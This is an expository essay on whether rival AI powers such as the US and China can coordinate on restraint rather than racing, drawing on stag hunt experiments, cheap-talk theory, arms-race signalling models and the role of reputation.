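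The chain cannot start if both governments know, and each knows that the other knows, that racing alone can never beat mutual restraint. Both equilibria would then remain. Rival AI powers can hardly be that sure, since they may disagree about whether the prize for racing alone exceeds the danger.

It is less clear whether people behave as if they reasoned this way. *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes* cites strong experimental support for the theory's predictions. But *An Experimental Study of Uncertainty in Coordination Games* found that private uncertainty about payoffs influenced subjects less than uncertainty about the number of players, and that their behaviour was further from the prediction when the uncertainty was about payoffs.

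Evolutionary models lead to the same equilibrium without any such reasoning. In these models, a population that makes rare mistakes spends almost all its time racing. In 1993, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, traced this to the number of mistakes needed to leave each equilibrium. Suppose that 100 players meet in random pairs to play the standard example. If all of them show restraint, about 13 simultaneous mistakes would make racing the best reply. If all of them race, it would take about 88 to make restraint the best reply, which is far less likely. The argument applies better to conventions among many players than to two states, because with only two players a single mistake can upset either equilibrium.

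### Why large groups fail

The best-known experiment on this problem is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Crawford describes it in detail. Groups of 14 to 16 students at Texas A&M University each chose a number from 1 to 7, without talking. Each student earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest number anyone in the group chose, minus $0.10 times their own number. Everyone earned $1.30 if they all chose 7 and $0.70 if they all chose 1, but a student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 got only $0.10. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest number, and the group played again.

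The students' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had gone down to 1. The experimenters then removed the cost of choosing high numbers, so choosing 7 carried no risk. 84% chose 7 at once, and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84% of the students went down to 1 within five rounds. They clearly understood the game and had just seen one another cooperate, but that wasn't enough to keep most of them cooperating once it was risky again.

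This collapse happened even though the threshold for choosing 7 is fairly low. A student who chooses 7 instead of 1 could gain or lose $0.60, so 7 is the better choice if there is at least an even chance that all the others will choose it. But in a group of 16, if the others decide independently, each must be about 95% likely to choose 7 for that chance to reach one half.

Pairs did much better in the same game. Weber reports in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* that 12 of 14 fixed pairs reached the best equilibrium. When students changed partners every round, their choices showed no clear trend. A student with a fixed partner could choose a high number partly to encourage the partner to do the same next time, which made less sense when partners changed every round. Weber also compiled results from several experiments with versions of this game, using each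 group's lowest choice in the fifth round.

| Players in the group | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 (best) | Lowest choice was 1 (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 | 5 | 0% | 100% |
| 9 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

The drop from two players to three is already large. This is discouraging for any AI agreement that fails if a single state stays out, and less so for one that depends mainly on the United States and China.

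Weber then showed that a large group can succeed if it starts small. None of his groups that began with 12 members kept the lowest choice above 1. Other groups began with two players and added newcomers on a schedule everyone knew, until they had 12. Several of these groups kept the lowest choice above 1, in some cases at 7, when the newcomers had seen the results of every earlier round, but every group fell to 1 when the newcomers had not. By analogy, two states might make an agreement work before others join, provided the others can see its record.

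### How payoffs affect two players

Even two players can fail to coordinate in stag hunt experiments. In *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001) compared three games with the same trust threshold, 80%, but different rewards for choosing correctly. For each game, they ran eight sessions of eight subjects, who met in random pairs for 75 rounds.

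The table below uses the figures Dal Bó and colleagues compiled for rounds 1 and 8. Losses are in units of the gain each player gets when both move from the safe equilibrium to the better one. The top row also includes a later experiment with equivalent payoffs.

| Loss from cooperating alone | Loss from abandoning a cooperator | Cooperating in round 1 | Cooperating in round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
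| 0.36 | 0.09 | 75% | 71% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 70% | 55% |
| 8 | 2 | 53% | 31% |

The same threshold therefore produced quite different behaviour. One explanation is that players learn to choose the best reply faster when the incentive to do so is stronger, and for most of them the best reply was the safe action. But as the incentive grew in these games, the safe action also became safer compared with the cooperative one. A follow-up, *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, separated the two changes. Players chose the safe action much more often when it became relatively safer, but strengthening the incentive alone had no effect on how often they chose each action.

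The follow-up compares the range of payoffs each action can bring. In the bottom row of the table, the safe action's range is only about 11% of the cooperative action's. The ratio is the same in the standard example, where racing brings 7 or 8 and restraint brings 0 or 9. So the standard example is a hard case by this measure as well as by its threshold.

Dal Bó and colleagues studied what predicts cooperation more generally, using data from eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects and 18 treatments. In the two treatments where cooperation was risk-dominant, at least 96% of subjects cooperated in round 8. Where safe play was risk-dominant, the rate ranged from 0% to 90%. Cooperation is therefore more likely to fail when the threshold is above one half, but it can still succeed. Some of the variation seems to come from how often the same two people met, since cooperation at a threshold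 of 80% was higher in experiments where pairs met more often.

They also ran a new experiment at Brown University, in which 70 students played 16 stag hunts at once in each of 15 rounds, with a new partner every round. Mutual cooperation was always worth 90 points and mutual safe play 60, while the other two payoffs varied. These are six of the 16 games.

| Trust threshold | Cooperating in round 1 | Cooperating in round 15 |
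|---|---|---|
| 24% | 84% | 97% |
| 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 67% | 44% | 10% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 91% | 40% | 9% |

Cooperation generally falls as the threshold rises, and the differences grow as players gain experience. But the game with a threshold of 80% ended with more cooperation than the one with a threshold of 47%, which risk dominance can't explain. Risk aversion wasn't the cause either. Another 70 students behaved in almost the same way when they played for chances of winning a fixed prize, a method designed to remove the effect of attitudes to risk.

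Cooperation in a game also depended on which other games appeared alongside it. In the 16-game experiment, cooperation in a game with a threshold of 62% fell from 47% to 20%, but when other students played that game on its own, cooperation rose to a high level. In the first round of the 16-game version, students were more likely to cooperate if the neighbouring games on the screen had low thresholds. Two governments quarrelling over trade and territory may likewise bring expectations from those disputes to an AI agreement, though the experiment doesn't test this.

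### How much the first round matters

In a 1991 experiment, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil changed the game so that a student's payoff depended on the middle choice in the group rather than the lowest. One timid player could no longer spoil the result for everyone. Crawford recounts that groups of nine nearly always settled on the first round's middle choice. A group that started at 4 tended to stay there, though everyone in it would have earned more at 7. When payoffs depended on the lowest choice, large groups fell to the lowest possible number wherever they started.

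The first months of an AI agreement could set expectations for a long time if the agreement can work without a few states, but an agreement that needs every state may fail even after a good start.

The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli warns against reading too much into such persistence. A bad first round may cause later failures by setting a precedent, but the group may also have some lasting trait, such as caution, that produces a bad result every time. This matters for policy because one early success could help a group that fails because of precedent, but would do little for players who return to the safe action anyway. The Brown students' indifference to the form of payment suggests that the trait is not their attitude to risk, but players might differ in other lasting ways, such as how far they trust strangers.

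### From students to governments

These experiments can show that players may not reach an equilibrium even when it is plainly better. The students knew the exact payoffs, had no quarrel with one another and faced only a small loss from a wrong choice, yet many groups still failed. Governments have no obvious advantage on any of these points. The experiments can also show which changes help, because the researchers altered one condition at a time.

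These results don't establish the probability that Washington and Beijing would fail to coordinate. The Texas students could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. Officials facing a possible catastrophe would presumably think harder, but they would also have more to fear from being the only side to show restraint, so it's unclear whether higher stakes would make them more or less likely to coordinate. Nobody knows the two governments' real payoffs either, so the trust threshold can only be guessed.

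Most of these experiments also tested individuals, whereas governments are organisations. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010) reported in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination* that teams achieved more efficient results in coordination games than individuals did. If that carries over to cabinets and ministries, the student experiments may understate how well governments can coordinate. Weber raises a similar doubt, noting that firms and communities far larger than any laboratory group manage to coordinate, though they usually start small and their members can talk.

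The success of fixed pairs is the laboratory result closest to the case of two AI powers, since neither power can change its partner. But the pairs played a game with a threshold of one half, and a student who chose 7 while the partner chose 1 gave up only 60 cents and could try again a minute later. A state that showed restraint alone in AI might lose far more than it could recover in later rounds, and it might not get a later round.

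## Can talk bring about coordination?

The players in those experiments could not talk to one another before choosing. When experimenters let players announce what they intend to do, cooperation often rises sharply, but the size of the effect varies. With talk, both players cooperated 86% of the time in one experiment and 18.5% in another that used a very similar game. Such announcements are called cheap talk, meaning messages that are not binding and do not themselves change anyone's payoff.

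### Why a rival might believe a promise

Suppose State A announces that it will restrain. If State B believes this, B restrains too, and A then gets 9 for keeping its word and 8 for breaking it. Economists call such a message self-committing, because a sender who expects to be believed has an incentive to do what it said. Joseph Farrell argued that when the players' announcements together describe an equilibrium, they make that equilibrium stand out and draw the players towards it (recounted in Blume and Ortmann 2007, *The effects of costless pre-play communication*).

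*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) argues, against a common view, that a message can matter even when sending it has no direct effect on either side's payoff. The listener acts on the message, and a misled listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. In the paper's example, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and asks a new employee, Sally, how able she is. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she tells the truth and the company can believe her. If the demanding job pays so well that she wants it whatever her ability, she always claims high ability, and the company learns nothing from her claim. In the first case her message is self-signalling, meaning that she wants the company to believe it only if it is true.

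Talk can fail even when nobody has a reason to lie. If the company ignores what Sally says, she has no reason to make her words informative, and if they aren't informative, the company is right to ignore them. This "babbling" equilibrium exists in every game with cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin find this outcome absurd when the speaker and listener share a language and an interest in the truth, since people normally start with what a statement means and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

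### Aumann's objection

In the standard example, B learns nothing from A's promise of restraint, because A would make it whatever its plans. Even if A means to race, it gets 8 if B restrains and only 7 if B races. If B saw an 80% chance of restraint before the promise, it should see the same chance afterwards, and it races because 80% is below the threshold of 7/8. Aumann concluded in a 1990 chapter, quoted by Charness, that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

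The message is self-committing but not self-signalling. This result depends on the payoff from racing alone, the only payoff that changes in the next table.

| Racer's payoff if the other restrains | Racer's payoff if the other races | What a racer wants its rival to believe | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | That it will restrain | 7/8 |
| 7 | 7 | It doesn't care | 7/9 |
| 6 | 7 | That it will race | 7/10 |

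Aumann's objection applies only to the first row, because a racer gains nothing by lying in the second and loses by lying in the third. In the second row, even a slight dislike of lying would keep the racer honest.

Farrell replied in 1988 that the objection is compelling if a player decides what to do before speaking, but less clearly so if the player speaks before deciding. A state that has not yet decided, and expects its rival to believe it, does best to promise restraint and then keep the promise.

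### Experiments with two players

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) reports an experiment that included a game of the second kind. A player who chose the safe action always received 800. If both players cooperated, each received 1,000, but a player who cooperated alone received nothing. In some sessions one player could announce an intention, and in others both announced at the same time.

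Clark and colleagues repeated the two-way version with students at the University of Manchester, who typed their announcements and met a new partner in each of ten rounds. Other students played a different game, in which the safe action paid 900 if the other player cooperated and 700 otherwise, so Aumann's objection applied. The trust threshold was 7/8, as in the standard example.

Charness had students in Barcelona play three games, and the objection applies to all of them. One player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, which the experimenters passed to the other player. In another treatment, senders had to record their action before writing the message, and the receivers knew this.

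| Experiment | Could a player gain by a false promise? | Who sent messages | Both cooperated without talk | Both cooperated with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues (last 11 of 22 rounds) | No | One player | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues (last 11 of 22 rounds) | No | Both players | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues | No | Both players | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues | Yes | Both players | 5.5% | 18.5% |
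| Charness | Yes | One player | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, action chosen before message | Yes | One player | 13% | 38% |

The Manchester results support Aumann. Players promised to cooperate about equally often in both games (85.5% of the time in the first and 81% in the second). But when both had promised, both kept their word in 137 of 148 cases in the first game and only 32 of 130 in the second. Talk also produced more mismatches in the second game, where one player cooperated alone in 47% of pairs with messages, compared with 27% without.

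In the Barcelona experiment, by contrast, both players cooperated in 77 of 90 cases with the payoffs of the standard example. Habitual honesty alone doesn't explain this, because when Charness gave other students a prisoner's dilemma, 79% of senders promised to cooperate and only about one in ten of those did so. The order of message and action also mattered, as Farrell had suspected. When senders chose their action before sending their message, two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two quickly settled on the safe action, and two were still mixed at the end.

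### Why the results differ

Differences in payoffs can't explain the gap between Manchester and Barcelona, because when Charness later ran the second Manchester game with his own procedure, both players cooperated in 84% of cases. He was not certain what caused the gap. A single message is easier to interpret than two simultaneous ones, which may clash. Students may also take a handwritten promise more seriously than a typed one, although the prisoner's dilemma shows that handwriting alone is not enough. Finally, the Barcelona students met partners from the same group of six, without knowing it, so a habit of keeping promises could develop more easily than in Manchester, where students never met the same person twice.

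Another possibility is that students in the two cities expected different things of one another and were right in both places. In Manchester, a player who had exchanged promises with a partner could expect cooperation only about half the time, well below the 7/8 needed to make cooperating the better choice, so it made sense to promise cooperation and then play safe. In Barcelona, senders kept 94% of their promises to cooperate, so it was better to believe them. Talk therefore has its own coordination problem, because it makes sense to keep a promise if the other player believes it, and to believe a promise if the other player will keep it. Two governments that have long discounted each other's statements may start with expectations closer to those in Manchester.

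One-way and two-way talk also work differently. In Cooper and colleagues' game, a lone sender who promised to cooperate got no reply and had to hope the receiver believed the promise. When both players spoke, each got some reassurance. Senders in this game also had less reason to promise cooperation, and when Charness repeated the game, a sixth of them announced the safe action instead.

Honest talk may not lead to the better equilibrium. Clark and colleagues ran a third game, like the last row of the payoff table above, in which players lost by making false promises. Only 48.5% of announcements were promises to cooperate. Mutual safe play paid 900 and mutual cooperation 1,000, so many players used their message to secure the 900. Two governments that found a race tolerable might likewise use talks to make it more predictable rather than to end it.

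### Larger groups

Blume and Ortmann gave groups of nine the same payoffs as the Texas students whose earnings depended on the lowest choice in the group. In eight of the groups, everyone sent a number from 1 to 7 as a message before each of eight rounds, and the screen showed how many people had sent each number. By the end, a majority was choosing 7 in six of these groups, but in none of the four groups without messages. A majority is a generous measure of success, since one low choice can reduce everyone's earnings. But average earnings were also higher with messages, at about $7.60 out of a possible $10.40, compared with about $4.40 without them.

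Messages did not make the students more cooperative in the first round, when about 80% chose 7 with or without them. But in three of the four groups that could not talk, someone chose 1 immediately and the rest soon followed. Groups that could talk more often avoided such a fall or recovered from it.

Messages didn't always help. In the two groups that failed despite messages, many members announced 7 and then chose a lower number. One group with messages had the lowest average earnings of any group, $3.90. When pay depended on the group's middle choice, which one timid member can hardly change, seven of eight groups with messages succeeded, compared with two of eight without. An AI agreement that can survive one defector should likewise depend less on any single government's word.

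### When each state doubts the other's motives

All these players knew each other's payoffs, but governments don't. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows how this uncertainty can cause an arms race between states that nearly always prefer peace, and how talk can help even though every state wants its rival to disarm.

In their model, each state gets 0 if both restrain, and a state that restrains alone loses d. Racing costs a state c, and racing alone also brings a gain of μ, so a lone racer gets μ − c. If both race, each loses its own c. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's. A state with a cost below μ races whatever its rival does. Any other state is an assurance type, which restrains if it believes the probability that its rival will restrain is at least (d − c)/(d − μ). This trust threshold is higher for assurance types with lower costs.

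In a hypothetical example of how doubt spreads, d is 12, μ is 0.5, and each state's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10.

1. 5% of states have costs below 0.5 and always race.
2. A state with a cost of 1 needs to be about 96% sure of its rival. It can be at most 95% sure, so it races too. The same is true of every state with a cost up to about 1.1, which brings the chance of facing a racer to 11%.
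3. That is enough to make states with slightly higher costs race. The chance rises to 17%, then 25%, then 34%, and after a few more steps it reaches 100%.

Both states are assurance types about 90% of the time, yet they always race. The general condition for this result is that F(c)d ≥ c for every cost c, where F(c) is the share of states with costs no higher than c. At every level of cost, there must be enough states with lower costs to frighten the states at that level into racing. If 5% of states always raced and all the others had costs close to 8, the chain would break at once, because a state with a cost of 8 needs to be only 35% sure that its rival will hold back. Separate private doubts, which seemed fairly harmless in the hunters' case, can therefore prevent coordination when states know little about how much trust their rivals need.

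The chain also breaks if just one state's motives become known to both sides. In the example, if both states know that State A has a cost above 1.1, A can safely show restraint despite a 5% risk, and B can rely on that. So a government may benefit from making its motives clear even if its rival stays secretive.

#### How talk helps

Now let both states send a message before they act. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which states with middling costs speak differently from all the rest:

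- States with the lowest costs, 21% of the total in the example, promise restraint and then race.
- The next 15% take a tough line and announce that they are ready to race.
- The remaining 64% promise restraint, and keep the promise if their rival has made it too.

If both states promise restraint, each acts as just described. If only one does, both race. If both take a tough line, both hold back, because each has shown that it is not a state that always races. States that always race prefer to pose as peaceful by promising restraint, since that gives them the best chance of racing while the other holds back.

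A moderately tough state accepts a higher risk of a race because its message removes doubt about what its rival will do. After an exchange of promises, there is still a 25% chance that the rival will race. A state with a cost of 3 would not hold back on those terms, because it needs to be 78% sure that its rival will hold back too. For states with higher costs, 75% is enough, and they avoid the tough line because it usually leads to a race.

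The next table applies Baliga and Sjöström's equations to the example with three values of μ. Without talk, both states race in all three cases.

| States that always race | Both restrain | One restrains alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

As states that always race become rarer, the chance of a race falls towards zero. Talk also lets deceivers exploit other states, much as it raised the number of lone cooperators in Manchester. Even so, states of every type in the example do better on average than they would if a race were certain.

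This equilibrium is consistent with Aumann's argument, since some states still make promises they intend to break. It shows that promises can carry information if some other states have a reason not to make them. But babbling is also an equilibrium, and it is hard to know whether governments would ever settle on such a roundabout code.

Baliga and Sjöström illustrate the three kinds of state with historical cases. They describe Britain's attempt in 1912 to avoid a naval race with Germany as a sincere offer that met a tough reply, and Hitler's signature of a naval accord in 1935 as a false promise. The 1963 test ban treaty may have been sincere on both sides. Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later reached arms control agreements with it. These cases make the categories plausible, but they were chosen to fit the model, so they do not test it.

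According to Baliga and Sjöström, talk of this kind cannot help in a prisoner's dilemma or remove the fear that a faulty warning system will lead the other side to attack by mistake. A state that sincerely intends not to attack could still do so after a false alarm.

### What governments can usefully tell each other

A state can declare its intent to hold back in order to raise a rival's estimate of the chance that it will, while evidence of danger can change what the rival wants. In the earlier model, which weighed the prize for racing against the risk of disaster, no promise could persuade a state to hold back if it put the risk from one racer at 2%. If test results persuaded that state that the risk was 5%, it would become an assurance type.

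Test results require less trust in the sender than unsupported claims do, if the other side can repeat the test on its own systems. But a government that wants its rival to slow down still has a motive to pick the most frightening results, and it may hesitate to share results that reveal what its systems can do. Each side also has to know that the other is convinced by the evidence, and examining the results together achieves this better than exchanging documents.

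An incident channel has the narrower purpose of keeping countries from mistaking accidents for attacks, for example when an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in the other. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up such a channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger for a notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson thinks that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

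A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so a convincing notification needs details that the victim can compare with its own records, such as when the agent got in and what it did. Governments also can't report incidents they don't know about, and Triolo points out that both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to disclose serious ones. Then they would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to report to each other. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) treats building a shared language as part of communication, alongside overcoming mistrust and deception.

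Rough categories may be more believable than exact figures. Farrell and Rabin explain this with a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which the speaker wants to exaggerate a little. If a government could report danger on a scale of 1 to 100, its rival would expect inflated scores and discount them. If it could report only "minor" or "grave", calling a minor danger grave might be too large an exaggeration to be worthwhile, for instance because it would provoke countermeasures the government did not want.

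A regular dialogue lets governments explain how they see the risks before anything goes wrong. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls this "risk conversation" the "low-hanging fruit" of talks between the two powers. It may also show each side how much trust the other needs, which is hidden in Baliga and Sjöström's model. But officials rarely speak only to their rivals. If a leader promises voters victory in the AI race and privately offers the other side limits, the other side has to guess which promise is sincere. Saying the same thing to both audiences would be more convincing, partly because a public promise can be hard to break, which begins to turn talk into precommitment.

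Experts who meet unofficially can compare technical findings, try out definitions, and explore proposals that neither government is ready to endorse, though they cannot promise anything on a government's behalf. They may also learn how officials on the other side actually think about the danger. This helps only if their own governments listen to them and don't suspect them of repeating an official line.

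Talks may also have to settle which agreement to make. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied players who want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, as two governments might if they disagreed over how to share the benefits of a joint AI project. He found that talk brings partial coordination, but never complete coordination if interests conflict even slightly. In such games, Charness expects one speaker to do better than two speaking at once, because a single proposal gives both players something to agree on, while competing proposals leave the choice unsettled. Governments could let one side or a third party propose a draft, then have both sides state whether they would keep to it.

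## Can a reputation for keeping agreements bring about coordination?

A government that doubts its rival's words can judge the rival by its record. A good record can create enough trust for coordination, provided that keeping the earlier promises required the rival to give something up. A state's reputation is what others expect of it based on that record. The state may keep its word because breaking it would lose it future cooperation. Its conduct may also help others judge whether it wants joint restraint at all.

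### The threat of losing future cooperation

Suppose two states play the standard example repeatedly, each using one of the two strategies from Skyrms's repeated prisoner's dilemma: always race, or restrain until the other races. If a state tries restraint against one that always races, it loses 7 in the first round and nothing afterwards, because it then races too. If it tries restraint against a state that also restrains until the other races, it gains 1 in the first round (9 instead of 8) and 2 in every later round (9 instead of 7). So the longer the game is likely to last, the less a state needs to trust the other for restraint to be worthwhile.

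| Chance of another round | Expected number of rounds | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 88% |
| 50% | 2 | 70% |
| 75% | 4 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 27% |

Racing in every round is still an equilibrium, however long the game lasts, because a state whose rival always races loses 7 each time it restrains. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2000) points out that when a game has a known number of rounds, any sequence of single-round equilibria is an equilibrium of the whole game. So two states could race throughout, restrain throughout or switch every other year.

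The table assumes that one act of racing ends cooperation for good. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, know of few if any cases in which a state has punished a breach so harshly. To explain why, they use the example of oil producers that agree to abandon their production limits forever if one of them cheats. When one does, they all go back to producing freely. Later, the cheat points out that it has lost more than it gained, and that everyone would be better off if the limits were restored. The others have good reason to agree, so a state that foresees this has less to fear from cheating.

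A short punishment can be enough if the temptation to cheat is small. When a lone racer gets 10, as in the prisoner's dilemma version of the game, a state gains 1 by cheating on a restrained rival and loses 2 in each round of mutual racing that follows. One such round deters a state that thinks the game is more likely than not to continue. If a lone racer gets 20, deterrence takes at least six rounds, which also hurt the victim.

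States outside the agreement may also react to a breach. Duffy and Feltovich (2006), in *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, describe a model by Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite in which players keep meeting new partners and each has a visible status that reflects past behaviour. This can sustain cooperation even between players who meet only once. Similarly, a state that broke an AI agreement might find others less willing to sell it chips or sign treaties with it. But Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, argues that excluding a cheating state from later agreements is self-defeating when others can't solve the problem without that state, as with climate change and nuclear proliferation. An AI agreement that excluded the United States or China would have the same weakness.

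### Learning what the rival wants

Suppose that a rival is either an assurance type or an opportunist, which would rather race alone than share in joint restraint. A state puts the chance of an assurance type at 60%. The rival then makes a small promise, which an assurance type always keeps and an opportunist keeps 30% of the time. If the rival keeps it, the chance that it is an assurance type rises to

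0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.83.

The numerator is the chance of meeting an assurance type that keeps its promise, and the denominator is the chance that either type keeps it. After a second kept promise, the 0.3 becomes 0.3² and the belief rises to 0.94, above the trust threshold of 7/8. If opportunists keep small promises 90% of the time, one kept promise raises the belief only to 0.625.

| How often opportunists keep a small promise | Belief after one kept promise | After two | Kept promises needed to pass 7/8 |
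|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.83 | 0.94 | 2 |
| 60% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.625 | 0.65 | 15 |

A broken promise can change a state's reputation more than a kept one. Suppose that assurance types break 5% of their promises by accident, while opportunists still break 70%. Two kept promises again raise the believed probability that a state is an assurance type to 0.94, but a single breach then lowers it to 0.52.

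Even if a state is 94% confident that its rival is an assurance type, the rival may not restrain, because an assurance type restrains only if it trusts the other side. For the overall chance of restraint to reach 7/8, an assurance type must be about 93% likely to restrain. Both states therefore need a good record, and each has to know that its own record has convinced the other.

### How costly should the first step be?

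The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this kind of learning. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) describes his model, in which two states play the same game twice, with stakes that can be lower in the first round. Each state knows its own type but not the other's. If the first-round stakes are too high, an assurance type is afraid to cooperate, but if they are too low, opportunists also cooperate so that they can exploit the other side when more is at stake.

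In the standard example, with a 60% chance that each state is an assurance type, an opportunist has the same payoffs except that it gets 9 from racing alone and 8 from joint restraint. The first round is worth half as much as the second. If assurance types restrain in the first round and opportunists race, each state learns the other's type, and two assurance types restrain again in the second round. An assurance type then expects a total of 10.9 if it starts with restraint and 10.8 if it starts by racing. An opportunist expects 11.1 if it starts by racing and 10.6 if it pretends to be an assurance type. Both types therefore do best by revealing their type in the first round.

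On its own, the first round would be a bad bet for the assurance type, since 60% is well below 7/8. It accepts the bet because it can gain from a trusting partner in the second round. If the first round were worth as much as the second, the assurance type would race because the risk would be too great. If the first round were worth only a fifth as much, an opportunist would do better by pretending to be the assurance type, so restraint would be weak evidence of a state's type.

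The next table gives the range of first steps that separate the types, as a percentage of the second-round stakes. In the last column, the opportunist gets 10 from racing alone and 9 from joint restraint.

| Chance that each state is an assurance type | First step that works | First step that works if the opportunist's prize is larger |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% to 55% | 53% to 55% |
| 50% | 25% to 33% | None |
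| 30% | 11.5% to 13% | None |
| 20% | 6.9% to 7.4% | None |

The middle column illustrates Kydd's main conclusion that some first step works however little the states trust each other. Kydd was replying to offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about one another. They had argued that such a step almost never exists in practice, because any gesture small enough for a nervous state to risk is also small enough for a deceiver to make. In this example, though, the range of steps that work becomes very narrow when trust is low. Two governments that each see a 20% chance that the other is trustworthy would have to find a step worth about 7% of the final stakes, without any agreed way of measuring the step or the stakes.

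Kydd's conclusion also depends on assurance types being more willing than opportunists to take a risk for the sake of later cooperation. In the last column, a trusted opportunist can gain 3 in the second round (10 instead of 7), whereas a trusted assurance type can gain only 2. The opportunist will therefore give up more to win trust, and if trust starts below about 58%, no first step can distinguish the two types. This is a serious problem for AI, because a state that expects an enormous gain from racing alone later could accept considerable restraint now.

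Reassurance also does not remove the unilateral equilibrium. Yoder and Haynes note that racing in both rounds is always an equilibrium of Kydd's model. Kydd set it aside because he thought it unrealistic that states with enough trust in each other would choose it. Yoder and Haynes add that cooperation in the first round may itself prompt both sides to cooperate in the second.

### How people respond to a partner's record

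Yoder and Haynes tested the model at Purdue University on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. The computer paired them at random, made each an assurance type or an opportunist, and told them the chance that their partner was an assurance type (one in three, one in two or two in three). The first-round stakes ranged from one fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. The second-round game had a trust threshold of one half, which made it much easier than the standard example.

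Pairs of assurance types cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the theory implies. Cooperation in the first round was also stronger evidence that a player was an assurance type when the stakes were higher. Assurance types made up less than 60% of first-round cooperators at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest.

But cooperation was much rarer than the model predicted. The model predicted that all pairs of assurance types would cooperate in the second round in 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. The highest cooperation rate, averaged over the three levels of trust, was just over 40%, and even the most trusting pairs reached only 54%. The least trusting pairs failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time at intermediate stakes.

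Many assurance types were too pessimistic, and as a group they defected 43% of the time in first rounds where they would have done better to cooperate. In one such case, cooperating earned an average of $0.91 over the two rounds and defecting earned $0.65. The defectors also raised their trust less after their partner cooperated, and they guessed the partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people rather than a rational response to danger. They acknowledge that policymakers may be more rational than students, but a government led by worst-case thinkers could easily dismiss a sincere gesture that involved a sacrifice.

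Duffy and Feltovich compared the effects of seeing a partner's past conduct and hearing what the partner intended to do. University of Pittsburgh students played ten rounds of each of several games, with a new partner in every round. In some sessions, one player in each pair could send a message about what they intended to do. In others, one player could see what their partner had done in the previous round.

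| | No information | Message | Partner's last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt: players cooperating | 61% | 84% | 76% |
| Stag hunt: pairs choosing the same action | 51% | 84% | 67% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: players cooperating | 22% | 40% | 40% |

The differences in cooperation in the stag hunt were not statistically significant, with only three sessions of each kind. However, pairs matched their actions significantly more often with messages than without any information.

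In the stag hunt, a player's previous choice predicted the next one fairly well. Students whose partner could see that they had just cooperated did so again 87% of the time, and those seen playing safe cooperated 41% of the time. Their partners used this information poorly. They cooperated with 56% of the students they had seen play safe and lost money on average, because cooperating was worthwhile in this game only if the other player was at least 75% likely to cooperate.

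Talk probably did well in the Pittsburgh stag hunt because the safe action paid 55 whatever the partner did, so nobody could gain from a false promise. In the prisoner's dilemma, where players can gain by lying, a player's last action matched the next one 72% of the time and messages were truthful 63% of the time. A state in the standard example can also gain from a false promise, which suggests that conduct would matter more, relative to talk, than it did in the stag hunt.

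In their later experiment, Duffy and Feltovich let one player see both the partner's message and last action. When the message and action agreed, stag hunt players did what both indicated at least 96% of the time. When they conflicted, the pairs did about as badly as pairs with no information. An offer of restraint may therefore do little good if the government making it has recently broken an agreement.

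Bracht and Feltovich found clearer evidence that conduct matters more than messages in a trust game, where an investor hands over money and relies on another player to return some of it. Showing investors the other player's previous decision substantially increased cooperation, while messages had little effect.

### Do governments judge each other by their records?

Governments know much more about each other's past than the students did, but political scientists disagree about how much governments use that knowledge. On one side, Guisinger and Smith (2002), in *Honest Threats*, argue that others believe a country or leader only while its record of honesty is intact. Leaders therefore keep their word in one crisis so that others will believe them in the next. Michael Tomz argues that reputation matters based on the history of government borrowing, where lenders can check a borrower's record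 of repayment. Downs and Jones mention a related example from the 1840s, when American states agreed to repay foreign creditors who could no longer sue them in federal court. The economist William English attributed this largely to the states' concern for their reputation.

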